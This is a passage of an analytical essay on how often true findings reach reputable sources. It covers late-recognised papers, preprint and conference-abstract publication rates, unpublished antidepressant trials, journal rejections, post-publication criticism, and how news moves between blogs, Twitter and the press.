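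Inventors and patent examiners also cite papers, so patents offer a check that doesn't depend on scientists' citing habits. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, looked for ten-year sleepers from 1980 to 1994 in patent records. Patents cited 16% of those in physics, 23% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. This suggests that many of them were useful, but the comparison favours the sleepers because every one in the study later drew at least 50 citations from scientists. A fairer comparison would be with equally cited papers that were not sleepers.

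On average, the first patent citation came 12 to 14 years after publication. Van Raan also found that this lag was about five years shorter for papers from the early 1990s than for those from the early 1980s. Right truncation probably explains some of this decrease. The patent records ended in about 2013, so a paper from 1980 could have a recorded lag of up to 33 years, but one from 1994 could have at most 19.

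Inventors sometimes noticed a paper before scientists did, so a claim that academics recognise late may already have reached people who want to make something with it. Van Raan and Winnink found that patents had cited 663 of their 5,247 five-year sleepers in medicine. Of those 663 papers, 313 were first cited in a patent within five years of publication, when scientists still rarely cited them.

### Papers that never woke

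Even among academics, a lack of citations doesn't prove that nobody knew about a paper. In 1935, a paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 1994, but Niels Bohr had published a reply within months of its appearance. Some ideas also become so familiar that people stop citing their source. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that hardly anyone who uses Euler's gamma function cites Euler.

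Citation counts don't show whether a paper is correct. Scientists may cite a paper to criticise it, and Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that authors have read only about a fifth of the papers they cite. A mistaken paper, like a correct one, can go largely uncited for years and then be widely cited.

Papers that were never recognised pose the hardest problem. Ke and colleagues left out 12.8 million papers that had never been cited, 36% of their database, because the coefficient cannot be used to distinguish a neglected discovery from a paper that deserved no notice. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers will stay that way "simply because they are not interesting". That is plausible, but nobody has checked a random sample.

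The capture rate, if extended to cover recognition instead of publication, depends heavily on how many neglected papers deserved recognition. In the medical study, about 4.3 million papers had hardly any citations in their first five years, and 5,247 of them were recognised later. If those 5,247 were the only ones that deserved it, medicine eventually recognised all its neglected discoveries. If they all deserved it but were part of a deserving 1%, there were about 43,000 such papers, and only 12% of them were recognised in the years that followed. The citation records would be identical in both cases, because they give the delay only for papers that were eventually recognised.

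## Follow-up studies of preprints, conference abstracts and unreported trials

To find out what journals miss, a researcher can list manuscripts as authors release them and later count how many have appeared in a journal. Unlike a list of papers recognised late, this method includes unpublished manuscripts, so it gives a publication rate. If authors post 1,000 manuscripts and journals publish 600 of them within two years, the two-year rate is 60%.

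Most of these studies measure only a publication rate, because they don't check whether the manuscripts were correct. Measuring a capture rate would also require an estimate of how many of the 400 were true. Studies of drug trials come closer to measuring a capture rate, because a government regulator examines the results whether or not a journal publishes them.

### Preprints

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online before other experts have reviewed it for a journal. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* followed about 37,600 preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server, up to November 2018. Journals had published 67.0% of those from 2013 to 2016 but only 20.0% of those from 2018, which had had little time to reach one. Half of the preprints that reached a journal did so within 166 days and 90% within 346 days, but the slowest took more than three and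 a half years. An earlier study of arXiv preprints found that the share published in journals levelled off at about 73%.

The true publication rate on bioRxiv is probably higher than 67%. The server finds journal versions largely by matching titles, and authors often change their titles. When the researchers searched by hand for 120 preprints that bioRxiv listed as unpublished, they found 37.5% of them in journals. If the same share of the preprints from 2013 to 2016 that were listed as unpublished had reached a journal, the publication rate for those years was about 79%.

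The true lag is probably longer too, because of right truncation. A preprint posted in August 2018 could count towards the median only if a journal published it within about four months. The median rose from 134 days in mid-2016 to 166, but some of that rise may be because the older preprints had had more time to be published. The lag also depends on when authors post. Journals published 122 of the preprints within a week of posting, presumably because they had already accepted them.

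Follow-up studies of medical preprints, many of them about COVID-19, have found very different rates. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, 2020) followed preprints on treatments and preventive measures. Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (*Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, 2023) followed preprints on disease prevention, about three-quarters of them related to COVID-19. Llor, Moragas and Maier (*Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints*, 2022) followed a much larger group from medRxiv, a medical preprint server. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (*Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, 2022) followed only preprints cited in four leading medical journals.

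| Study | Preprints | Time allowed | How the researchers found journal versions | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 338 | Under 8 months | Searches, an algorithm and emails to authors | 20% |
| Sommer and colleagues | 329 | 12 months | medRxiv's records, hand searches and emails to authors | 48.9% |
| Llor and colleagues | 3,343 | About 21 to 33 months | medRxiv's records | 52.1% |
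| Gehanno and colleagues | 182 | Roughly 10 to 20 months | Hand searches | 68.1% |

Much of the variation comes from how long the researchers waited before counting. An even earlier count, in *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found journal versions of only 6.9% of medRxiv's preprints. The median lag across the three servers in that study was 24 days, and the longest was 117. Because the count missed preprints that journals published later, these figures understate both the share that reached journals and the time it took.

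In March 2022, medRxiv listed 51.2% of the preprints that Llor and colleagues studied as published. By October the figure was 52.1%, a gain of 30 papers, and they concluded that the share was unlikely to change much. But medRxiv may have failed to link some preprints to their journal versions, which could also explain the plateau. Gehanno and colleagues found journal versions of 124 of the 182 preprints they studied, and medRxiv had no link for 53 of the 124. If medRxiv missed the same proportion of journal versions in Llor and colleagues' sample, the real publication rate would have been about 91%.

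The plateau is probably real, though at a level somewhat above 52%. Sommer and colleagues searched by hand and still found only 47.9% of their COVID-19 preprints in journals within a year. The preprints that were published took a median of 4.7 months, compared with 7.0 months for other subjects, so it seems unlikely that many more were published later.

Preprints that experts single out seem more likely to be published in journals. *Publication and Impact of Preprints Included in the First 100 Editions* followed those that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose for its COVID-19 bulletin. Excluding the most recent ones, journals had published 67.8%, almost the same share as among preprints that leading journals cited. But journals had already published 51 of those cited preprints when they were cited. Of the other 131, only 55.7% were published later, which is close to the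 rate for COVID-19 preprints in general.

The kind of study made a larger difference. In Sommer and colleagues' sample, 71.4% of cross-sectional studies, which survey a population at one time, appeared in a journal within a year, compared with 32.0% of diagnostic test studies.

### Conference abstracts

Medical researchers often present results in a short conference abstract before they write a full paper. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) combined 425 follow-ups covering 307,028 abstracts, mostly in biomedicine. Of these abstracts, 37.3% had led to a full publication, usually a journal article. Because the follow-ups varied in length, the researchers also used survival analysis, which counts each abstract only for as long as somebody followed it. They estimated that 46.4% of all abstracts, and 68.7% of those reporting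 randomised or other controlled trials, were published in full within ten years.

About three in ten trials had still not been published in full after a decade, although patients had volunteered for them and taken risks. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* calls this an ethical failure, because researchers had promised those patients that they would be contributing to science. The abstracts usually survive in conference proceedings, but they are hard to find and give few details.

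Publication also depended on the results. Abstracts with a statistically significant result were 1.31 times as likely to reach full publication as those without one. If journals published 40% of the abstracts without a significant result, they would publish about 52% of those with one. If half of all abstracts had significant results, 57% of the published ones would. The distortion may be larger, since researchers with disappointing results may never send an abstract to a conference, and follow-up studies of abstracts don't include those results.

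Abstracts that the follow-up researchers rated as higher quality were also 1.46 times as likely to reach full publication, though this figure comes from only 12 follow-ups. So the step from abstract to paper filters out some weak work, but also sound studies that found no effect.

Scherer and colleagues report that studies from English-speaking countries reached full publication more often than others, and suggest that studies from elsewhere may be underrepresented in the scientific literature. Publication rates were also higher, averaging 52.2%, in follow-up studies that were written in English and came from a native English-speaking country. Some follow-ups may have missed articles in other languages because those articles are not in the main databases. Those findings would have reached a journal, but a search tool or encyclopedia that relied on English sources would still lack them.

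### Antidepressant trials

A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, so the company can't hide a failed trial or change what the trial was meant to measure. The FDA therefore has the results before anyone knows which will reach a journal, and its reviewers judge them without relying on journals.

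In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared these files with the published articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure, and nearly all of those were published. Of the rest, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a conclusion that conflicted with the FDA's, and only a few were published with one that matched. More than 90% of the published trials therefore seemed to have succeeded.

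The gaps also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers measure an antidepressant's effect as the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and those on placebo, divided by how much improvement varies among patients. The FDA's data gave an average effect of 0.31 and the journals gave 0.41, about a third more. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. Companies had left 67% of bupropion trials unpublished but published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac). Fluoxetine's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because some articles had reported their analyses selectively.

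*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, they had reported 7 accurately (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs) and had not published 6.

Neither of the remaining two trials had shown a significant benefit from desvenlafaxine, but a single article combined them and reported that the drug worked. The article used a different method from the planned one to deal with patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that the combined result would not have been significant under the planned method. The article gave the two trials' separate, nonsignificant results on the fifth page of its results section. A study that only checked whether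 each trial had an article would count both as published.

Five of the six missing trials tested one drug, vilazodone. It had succeeded in two trials and failed in five, and only the two successes were in journals. Its effect size was 0.28 in journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. Across all four drugs, the effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the exaggeration was half what it had been for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. With so few trials, one company's decisions could change the result considerably, but the improvement fits what other researchers have found for heart and diabetes drugs.

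Turner and colleagues give much of the credit to new rules. From 2005, leading medical journals required companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required registration and reporting of results for many trials. But enforcement has been lax, and the government has left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

These trials are strong evidence against the redundancy assumption, at least where somebody has a financial reason to withhold a result. Companies had already paid for the trials and the FDA had checked them, so doubtful quality and lack of time are poor explanations for the pattern. Reading more journal articles would not have helped, because they had all gone through the same selection. At the 11% rate for the older drugs, a reader who heard that a trial had failed would have learned almost nothing from finding no article about it.

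The missing results were still in a reputable source, because the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. A search tool limited to peer-reviewed journals would have missed them, but one that also included government documents could have found them.

### Unpublished does not mean lost

Most manuscripts have no regulator to vouch for them, and they can fail to reach a journal for many reasons, such as being wrong or still awaiting publication. Oikonomidi and colleagues emailed authors about 272 preprints that had no journal version and received 123 replies. The respondents had already submitted 107 of these preprints to a journal, had 2 more accepted, and did not intend to submit 5.

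Sommer and colleagues asked why 152 preprints had not reached a journal within a year, and got usable answers from only 12 authors. Seven mentioned rejection by a journal and three a lack of time. One said the preprint had already received attention, and another had never meant to publish it in a journal. Three of the rejected authors said the journal had found their work insufficiently novel. If the journals were right, much of what these three reported was already in a reputable source. Twelve authors can't represent the rest, but their answers show that we can learn little about what was lost from a publication rate alone.

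The same finding can also reach a journal in someone else's paper, as when a second physicist rediscovered Larry Romans's result. Follow-up studies look for the same authors or a similar title, so they would count the original as unpublished.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose journals publish 60 of 100 preprints, and 54 of those 60 are correct. If 20 of the other 40 are also correct, and the findings of 8 of these appear in other papers, then the findings of 62 of the 74 correct preprints have reached a journal, a capture rate of 84%. If instead 36 of the other 40 are correct and none of their findings appear elsewhere, the capture rate is only 60% (54 of 90), even though the publication rate is still 60%.

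Even when a preprint is published, its claims may have changed. Gehanno and colleagues found that the data had changed in 54 of their 124 published preprints, and in 18 of those the conclusion had changed too. Only 38% of the 182 preprints reached a journal with the same data and the same conclusion. In one study of New York patients, the number of participants rose from 4,103 in the preprint to 5,279 in the article. The odds ratio for hospital admission in people over 75, compared with a younger group, fell from 66.8 to 37.9.

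Sommer and colleagues found fewer changes because they compared only the main result. In 4.4% of their preprints that were later published in journals, that result changed by more than 25% or in some equally basic way, and in 3.1% the substance of the conclusion changed. Some changes correct mistakes, while others come from adding patients after an early report. Both are reasons to wait for the journal version. But judging by these figures, a reader who used the preprints would usually have reached the same main conclusion several months earlier.

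### arXiv's cap on submissions

Preprint servers also screen submissions, and arXiv's volunteer moderators have had much more to screen. AI tools have made papers much faster to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support requests that month. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once, and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

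Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and authors who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks.

When thin papers make up a larger share of submissions, they also make up a larger share of accepted papers, even if moderators are as careful as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderators accept every good paper and mistakenly accept 5% of thin ones. If they receive 19,000 good papers and 1,000 thin ones, they accept 50 thin papers, or about 0.3% of everything they accept. If they receive 20,000 of each, they accept 1,000 thin papers, or nearly 5%. To get back to the old proportion, they would have to cut their error rate from 5% to about 0.3%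 while checking twice as many papers.

A cap on submissions reduces moderators' work without requiring anyone to judge more papers, but it treats a prolific author's good and bad papers alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. An author with three sound results in a month must hold one back or post it somewhere less reputable, so the cap can delay a true claim before it reaches any journal. Few scientists write that many papers on their own, though AI tools are making it easier.

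The growth in submissions also makes older publication rates a poor guide to new preprints. An author who splits one study into three preprints and later publishes a single article leaves two counted as unpublished, even if the article contains everything in all three. If journals kept publishing 14,000 preprints a month while submissions rose from 20,000 to 40,000, the publication rate would fall from 70% to 35%, even if every sound paper were still published.

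## What journal editors turn away: rejected manuscripts and outside reports of error

A publication rate doesn't distinguish between manuscripts that editors rejected and those that researchers never submitted. For drug trials, editors may be the smaller part of the problem. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* examined 472 trials submitted to eight medical journals between January 2010 and April 2012. The journals published 20.9% of those with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results. Editors could still have had some preference for positive trials, because researchers may have submitted only the best of their negative ones. But if editors treated the antidepressant trials the same way, most of the missing ones probably never reached a journal.

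Editors turn away many other manuscripts. Journals keep their rejections confidential, so researchers need a journal's cooperation or access to its files to find out what happened to those manuscripts.

### Three medical journals

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero obtained records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), an article on the news site Phys.org, reports that the journals rejected 946 of them. Editors at one or more of the journals desk-rejected 722 of these, meaning they turned them down without sending them to outside reviewers. Other journals later published 757 of the 946, or 80%.

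On average, accepted papers later received more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review received more than desk-rejected ones. Papers that reviewers had scored highly also tended to get more citations, whether or not the journal accepted them. But Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes the correlation between scores and citations as weak among the 89 papers rejected after review, and as too weak to rule out chance among the 40 accepted after review.

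The 14 most cited papers, roughly the top 2% of those eventually published, did not fit this pattern. The three journals had rejected all of them, 12 without sending them out for peer review. This led Siler, Lee and Bero to ask whether peer review is badly suited to recognising the most important research.

This result is only weak evidence against the journals' judgment. They accepted just 62 manuscripts, about 8% of those that were eventually published anywhere. If they had picked papers at random, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, with a one in three chance of accepting none. They did accept the 15th. Desk rejections made up 76% of all rejections, so chance would have put about 11 of the 14 in that group. The journals therefore did no better than chance with the top 14, but there is no good evidence that they did worse. That is still a poor record, because publication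 in a famous journal itself attracts citations.

Journals can be right on average and still miss most of the best papers, because they reject so many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they accept 60 papers, each with a 5% chance of becoming a great success, and reject 760, each with a 1.5% chance. We would expect 3 successes among the accepted papers and about 11 among the rejected ones. Nearly 80% of the successes would be rejected papers, even though an accepted paper is more than three times as likely to succeed.

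Some of the 14 rejections may not have been mistakes. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), writing as executive editor of the BMJ, separates two decisions that authors often confuse. Specialists assess whether researchers did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, while editors choose what will interest their readers. The BMJ's research editors look for work that could change clinical practice rather than work that other scientists will cite. A desk rejection on those grounds is weak evidence that a paper is wrong, and a specialist journal may suit the paper better.

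A high citation count also doesn't show that a paper was unconventional. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* objects that Siler, Lee and Bero provide "absolutely no data" for the theory that reviewers reject radical work. That seems right, since they counted citations and did not assess how unusual each paper's ideas were.

### Larger samples

Larger studies suggest that editors and reviewers have some ability to recognise future successes. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) covers 29,868 submissions to four leading economics journals, which desk-rejected between 20% and 60% of them. Economists usually circulate drafts, whose citations Google Scholar counts, so Card and DellaVigna could track citations even to papers that no journal published.

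Papers that editors sent to reviewers went on to get about twice as many citations as desk-rejected papers with similar authors and subjects. Publication could explain part of that gap, but even papers rejected after review got about 80% more citations than desk-rejected ones. Editors therefore learn something from a quick look, but not very much. Their first impression explained only about 10% of the variation in citations that remained after accounting for field and authors.

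Reviewers' recommendations predicted both how papers did on average and which would be among the most cited. The medical study had only 14 papers at the top, so it could easily have missed an ability to predict of this size.

Card and DellaVigna also found a consistent error, if citations are a fair measure of quality. Among papers at the same stage with the same estimated chance of getting past the editor's desk, those by authors with at least four recent publications got roughly 2.7 times as many citations as those by authors with one or none. To test whether well-known economists get more citations than they deserve, Card and DellaVigna showed specialists pairs of papers, one by prolific authors and one by less prolific authors, and asked how many citations each should have. The specialists saw no sign that the prolific authors had too many. Editors and reviewers therefore seem to have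 held established authors to a higher standard, and turned away some of their better work as a result.

In ecology, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors about the history of 10,580 published papers for *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*. Editors were 23% as likely to desk-reject a paper that later became highly cited as they were to desk-reject an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. Only 3.8% of rejected papers ended up with more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. This figure slightly overstates how well editors judged, because most of the rejected papers appeared in less prominent journals, where any paper would get fewer citations. The study also has survivorship bias, because it began with published papers. Authors also seem to have left out some rejections, since the rejection rates they reported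 were 58% to 71% of the true ones at the five journals where Paine and Fox could check.

*Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (Sikdar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2017) found that papers accepted by the *Journal of High Energy Physics* averaged 31.89 citations, while rejected ones averaged 9.45. But one paper that the journal rejected after two rounds of review later appeared in *Physics Letters B* and collected 1,209 citations.

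Whether a journal rejects a manuscript depends partly on which editor reads it. *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process*, on the publisher Elsevier's website, describes an experiment in which ten editors independently judged 40 manuscripts, half of which had been rejected without peer review the year before. At least seven of the ten agreed on 29 of the 40, whereas coin tosses would have produced that much agreement on about 14. The editors split almost evenly on the other 11, so a different editor could easily have made a different decision on those.

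### *Science* and *Science Advances*

The largest recent study covers two journals that publish research from every field. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, analysed 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* over five years. According to the University of Vermont, where Zhang works, editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* before peer review. Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* gives the numbers at each stage for *Science*:

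| Stage | Papers entering | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's first look | 68,047 | 20,755 |
| Quick scoring by a board of outside scientists | 47,292 | 35,447 |
| Full peer review | 11,845 | 7,664 |

*Science* accepted the remaining 4,181, or 6%. It made 88% of its rejections before full peer review. Most rejected papers therefore received no detailed assessment of whether they were correct, so a rejection from *Science* is very weak evidence of whether a paper is true.

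The acceptance rate was 11.6% for papers whose corresponding authors worked at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for those from the least prestigious. Papers from China were less than a third as likely to be accepted as papers from the United States or Canada. These patterns were generally stronger in the editors' screening than in peer review, as we would expect if editors with little time used an author's institution to help judge the work. That would be a mild form of source exclusion within science.

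But the study can't establish this, because Zhang and colleagues had no way to assess the manuscripts' quality. Zhang notes that Chinese institutions have rewarded researchers for submitting to these journals, which may have brought in more papers that were a poor fit. The economics journals were also more likely to accept papers by authors with strong records, and only later citations showed that the journals had held those authors to a higher standard. The acceptance rates at *Science* are compatible with favouritism towards prestigious institutions, no favouritism, or some bias against them.

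Acceptance rates have probably fallen since the study, because submissions to the two journals rose from about 22,000 a year then to more than 50,000 in 2025.

### Where rejected papers go

Most rejected papers are published elsewhere, so how much truth an encyclopedia loses through editors' mistakes depends on which journals it accepts as sources. An encyclopedia that used only the three medical journals could have drawn on 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts and none of the 14 most cited. One that accepted any journal could have drawn on about 80% of the manuscripts, including all 14.

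Chen, Rider and colleagues found a lower share in *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications*, which traced 126,000 submissions that 62 physics journals rejected between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 59.3% were eventually published. As with unpublished preprints, nobody knows how many of the rest were correct.

Rejected papers usually move down the ranking of journals. Paine and Fox found that authors sent 78% of them to a journal with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Papers first sent to a smaller journal can also move up. According to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, 57% of the papers that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* rejected and other journals later published went to a journal with a higher impact factor. A rule that admits only the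 top journals in a field will therefore miss most rejected work, but not all.

Rejection also causes delay. In the ecology survey, papers with at least one rejection took an average of 478 days from first submission to publication, and each rejection added about 234 days. Important work may get through faster. Clancy notes that none of the highly cited papers in the medical study took more than 500 days to find a journal. Other editors may have quickly seen their value, or desk rejection, which takes little time, may have let authors try elsewhere soon.

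Chen and colleagues compared rejected papers that reviewers and editors had judged about equally good. Authors in North America, Europe and Oceania were 6.7% more likely to publish theirs elsewhere than authors in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and those who succeeded did so about 23 days sooner. Experience of publishing and of working with Western colleagues seemed to explain much of the difference. If so, some sound findings go unpublished because their authors don't know how to respond to a rejection.

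### Criticism of published papers

Editors also decide whether a journal's readers learn about mistakes in papers it has already published. Critics often post their objections on blogs or on PubPeer, a website where people can comment anonymously on published papers. Some critics, such as the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, search papers for duplicated or altered images. In these cases the mistake is in a reputable source and the correction is in a marginal one, so a rule that admits journals but excludes blogs will miss the correction until the journal publishes a letter, a correction or a retraction.

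*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined how easily criticism gets into 330 leading journals, 15 from each of 22 disciplines. Only 207 (63%) accepted it. Many of those set a length limit and a deadline, typically 1,000 words and 12 weeks after the paper appeared. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. All 15 clinical medicine journals accepted criticism, but their typical deadline was only four weeks.

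Such deadlines exclude criticism that takes time to prepare. A critic who spends six months trying to repeat an experiment will miss a 12-week deadline, however strong the evidence. The critic must then persuade the editors to issue a correction, or submit a new paper to a journal and face further delays if it is rejected. Writing a blog post instead would take an afternoon.

Journals publish very little criticism of their articles. Among 2,066 randomly chosen articles from 2018, all in journals that accepted criticism, only 39 (1.9%) had any linked to them. Whether that is too few depends on how many of the articles contained serious errors. Assuming the critics found the right ones, the journals would have published criticism of nearly all the seriously flawed articles if these made up 2% of the sample, but of fewer than one in ten if they made up 20%.

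It is also hard to tell how often critics are right. The 39 articles drew 58 critiques. Authors replied to 44 of them, and in 41 replies they asserted that their original conclusions had not changed. These replies show how rarely authors concede in print, but they are poor evidence that the critics were wrong, because the authors were judging their own work. Counting corrections and retractions instead would be circular, because a journal reluctant to admit a mistake may ignore a sound criticism, which would then count as wrong.

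The problem is less severe for duplicated images, because anyone with the paper can compare the pictures without waiting for the journal. But the comparison may not show whether the authors cheated or mixed up two files, and the paper's main conclusion may hold even if a critic is right about one picture. An investigator usually needs the original images, which the authors hold, to settle those questions.

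An invented example shows why the critics' accuracy matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers reach a false conclusion. Outside critics correctly identify 20 of these and wrongly attack 10 sound papers, and journals retract 5 of the 20. A reader who trusts every paper that hasn't been retracted will believe 45 false conclusions. A reader who distrusts every criticised paper will believe only 30, but will also doubt 10 sound papers. If the critics had wrongly attacked 200 sound papers, most readers would do better to wait for the journals to act.

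## Tracing stories between blogs, social media and the established press

Websites record when they publish something, so researchers can follow a news story from site to site, hour by hour. But the same story is hard to recognise when every writer tells it differently. In *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009), the computer scientists Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg therefore followed quotations, which writers mostly copy intact.

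### Phrase tracking

According to ScienceBlog's *'Lipstick on a pig'*, the three researchers collected 90 million articles from 1.6 million sites, including about 20,000 mainstream ones, during a three-month period before the 2008 American presidential election. Their program clustered short quotations with longer ones that contained them, allowing for small changes in wording. If one site quoted Barack Obama's phrase "lipstick on a pig" and another quoted the whole sentence, both quotations would belong to the same cluster. The researchers treated each cluster as a story and counted its mentions over time.

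Mentions on blogs peaked about 2.5 hours after mentions on news sites. Only 3.5% of the stories appeared first mainly on blogs and then moved to mainstream media.

The news sites peaked first, and the 2.5 hours is the time between peaks rather than first appearances, so it is not a lag from marginal to reputable sources. Nieman Lab's *In the news cycle, memes spread more like a heartbeat* (2009) points out that a small rise on the less prominent sites usually came before either peak.

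The writer Scott Rosenberg objected on his blog, Wordyard (2009), that the study tracked soundbites and not news. Reporters follow candidates with microphones, so they publish the candidates' words first. The near-collapse of the financial system that autumn appears in the data only as a few phrases, such as "fundamentals of our economy are strong". If a blogger had worked out from published accounts that a bank was insolvent, the post would not have appeared in the data unless other people quoted it.

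The other main objection is to how the study defined "mainstream". The researchers counted a site as mainstream if Google News indexed it, and Nieman Lab found that this included many political blogs, among them Hot Air and Daily Kos. If a story went from Hot Air to CNN, the researchers would have recorded it as starting in the mainstream. An encyclopedia editor who excludes blogs would say it had moved from a blog into the mainstream, so for that editor the 3.5% figure is probably too low. Kleinberg replied that they had to draw the line somewhere. He later told The Christian Science Monitor (*Lines blur between blogs, newspapers*) that he probably wouldn't divide sites into news and blogs again, because they form a continuum.

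Nieman Lab's *How to get ahead of the meme* (2009) reports that the blog Hot Air mentioned phrases an average of 26.5 hours before they peaked. This doesn't mean it broke the stories, because nearly all the popular phrases came from the candidates' own public statements. Bloggers did sometimes add information. When Sarah Palin quoted Ronald Reagan at the end of a debate, they quickly traced the line to a 1961 speech against Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The quotation attracted wide attention more than a week later, when Medicare briefly became a campaign issue. Phrase counts can't show whether reporters learned of the speech from the bloggers or found it themselves.

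### What the 3.5% measures

The 3.5% is a share of the stories that became prominent enough to track. A capture rate would be the share of true stories broken by bloggers that the press then picked up. If 1,000 stories became prominent, 35 came from blogs. If all 35 were true and bloggers had broken 50 true stories in total, the capture rate was 70%. If they had broken 5,000, it was 0.7%. The study's figure would be 3.5% in both cases.

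The figure shows that someone who read only sites in Google News would have missed very few of the widely discussed quotations. This supports the redundancy assumption for campaign soundbites, which are about the easiest content to duplicate. The figure doesn't measure whether the quoted claims were true, since a newspaper can correctly quote a politician's false accusation.

### Repetition in Baltimore

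The best evidence that most news also appears elsewhere comes from Pew Research Center's *A Study of the News Ecosystem of One American City*. Its researchers identified 53 outlets that covered local news in Baltimore, from television stations to one-person blogs, and studied them during one week in July 2009. They also traced six of the week's biggest stories from outlet to outlet and found that 83% of the reports on those stories added nothing new.

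Of the 17% of reports that contained new information, newspapers produced 61%, television 28%, radio 7%, and blogs and other new media 4%. New-media reports with new information therefore made up about 0.7% of all reports, so by that count someone who ignored every blog in Baltimore would have missed almost nothing new.

But the researchers chose the six from among the biggest stories of the week, which other outlets tend to copy. A fact that one blogger reported and nobody repeated had little chance of being in the sample. Much of the repetition was also among established outlets. The week's largest story, about juvenile justice, produced 78 pieces, but the *Baltimore Sun* and the television station WBAL did almost all the reporting. A reader could have skipped most of the other outlets without missing much, but most of the copies would not have existed if the *Sun* and WBAL had not covered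 the story.

Repetition of a claim is also much weaker evidence than independent corroboration. Government officials initiated 63% of the reports, and first accounts often copied official press releases word for word without attribution. An editor who wants several sources for a claim could find ten articles that all depend on one press release.

One of the six stories did begin in a marginal source. A niche website reported that Maryland's transit agency planned to put listening devices on buses. Other outlets missed the story for days, until a *Sun* reporter saw the website's report and wrote about it. The agency dropped the plan within hours. We can't infer from this that one in six stories migrates, because the researchers deliberately included some stories that involved new media. The story also probably wouldn't have become big enough to study if the reporter hadn't seen the website.

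### Twitter and the newswires

Twitter had a better chance than the election blogs of beating the press because eyewitnesses post on it. In *Can Twitter Replace Newswire for Breaking News?*, Petrovic, Osborne and colleagues compared 77 days of tweets from 2011 with newswire reports. Neither source was consistently ahead on major events. Press Gazette reports that Twitter was first with eight of them and roughly tied on another four. Twitter was faster with the Oslo car bomb and the start of the London riots. The newswires were more than 15 minutes ahead on the fall of Tripoli and the arrest of Goran Hadžić, a Serb leader wanted for war crimes.

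Petrovic and colleagues found many minor events on Twitter that the newswires did not cover. Local papers, which the study did not include, may have reported some of them. But a search tool limited to newswires would never have found these events, whereas it would usually have been at most minutes behind Twitter on major ones.

Reuters researchers estimated that 10–20% of news breaks first on Twitter, according to *Reuters Tracer* (2017), which describes the agency's system for finding news there. Like the 3.5%, this is a share of the news, not of the true claims on Twitter. It may be higher than the 3.5% partly because Twitter carries official announcements as well as amateur reports. One of the two Baltimore stories that new media broke came from the police department's Twitter feed, so a rule against citing tweets would exclude some official statements.

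Reuters' system used only 2% of all tweets, yet it found almost 70% of the headlines that Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN published. Most of what large news organisations reported was therefore also on Twitter. The redundancy assumption holds only if the reverse is true and these organisations reported most of what was on Twitter. The long tail of minor events suggests that they didn't.

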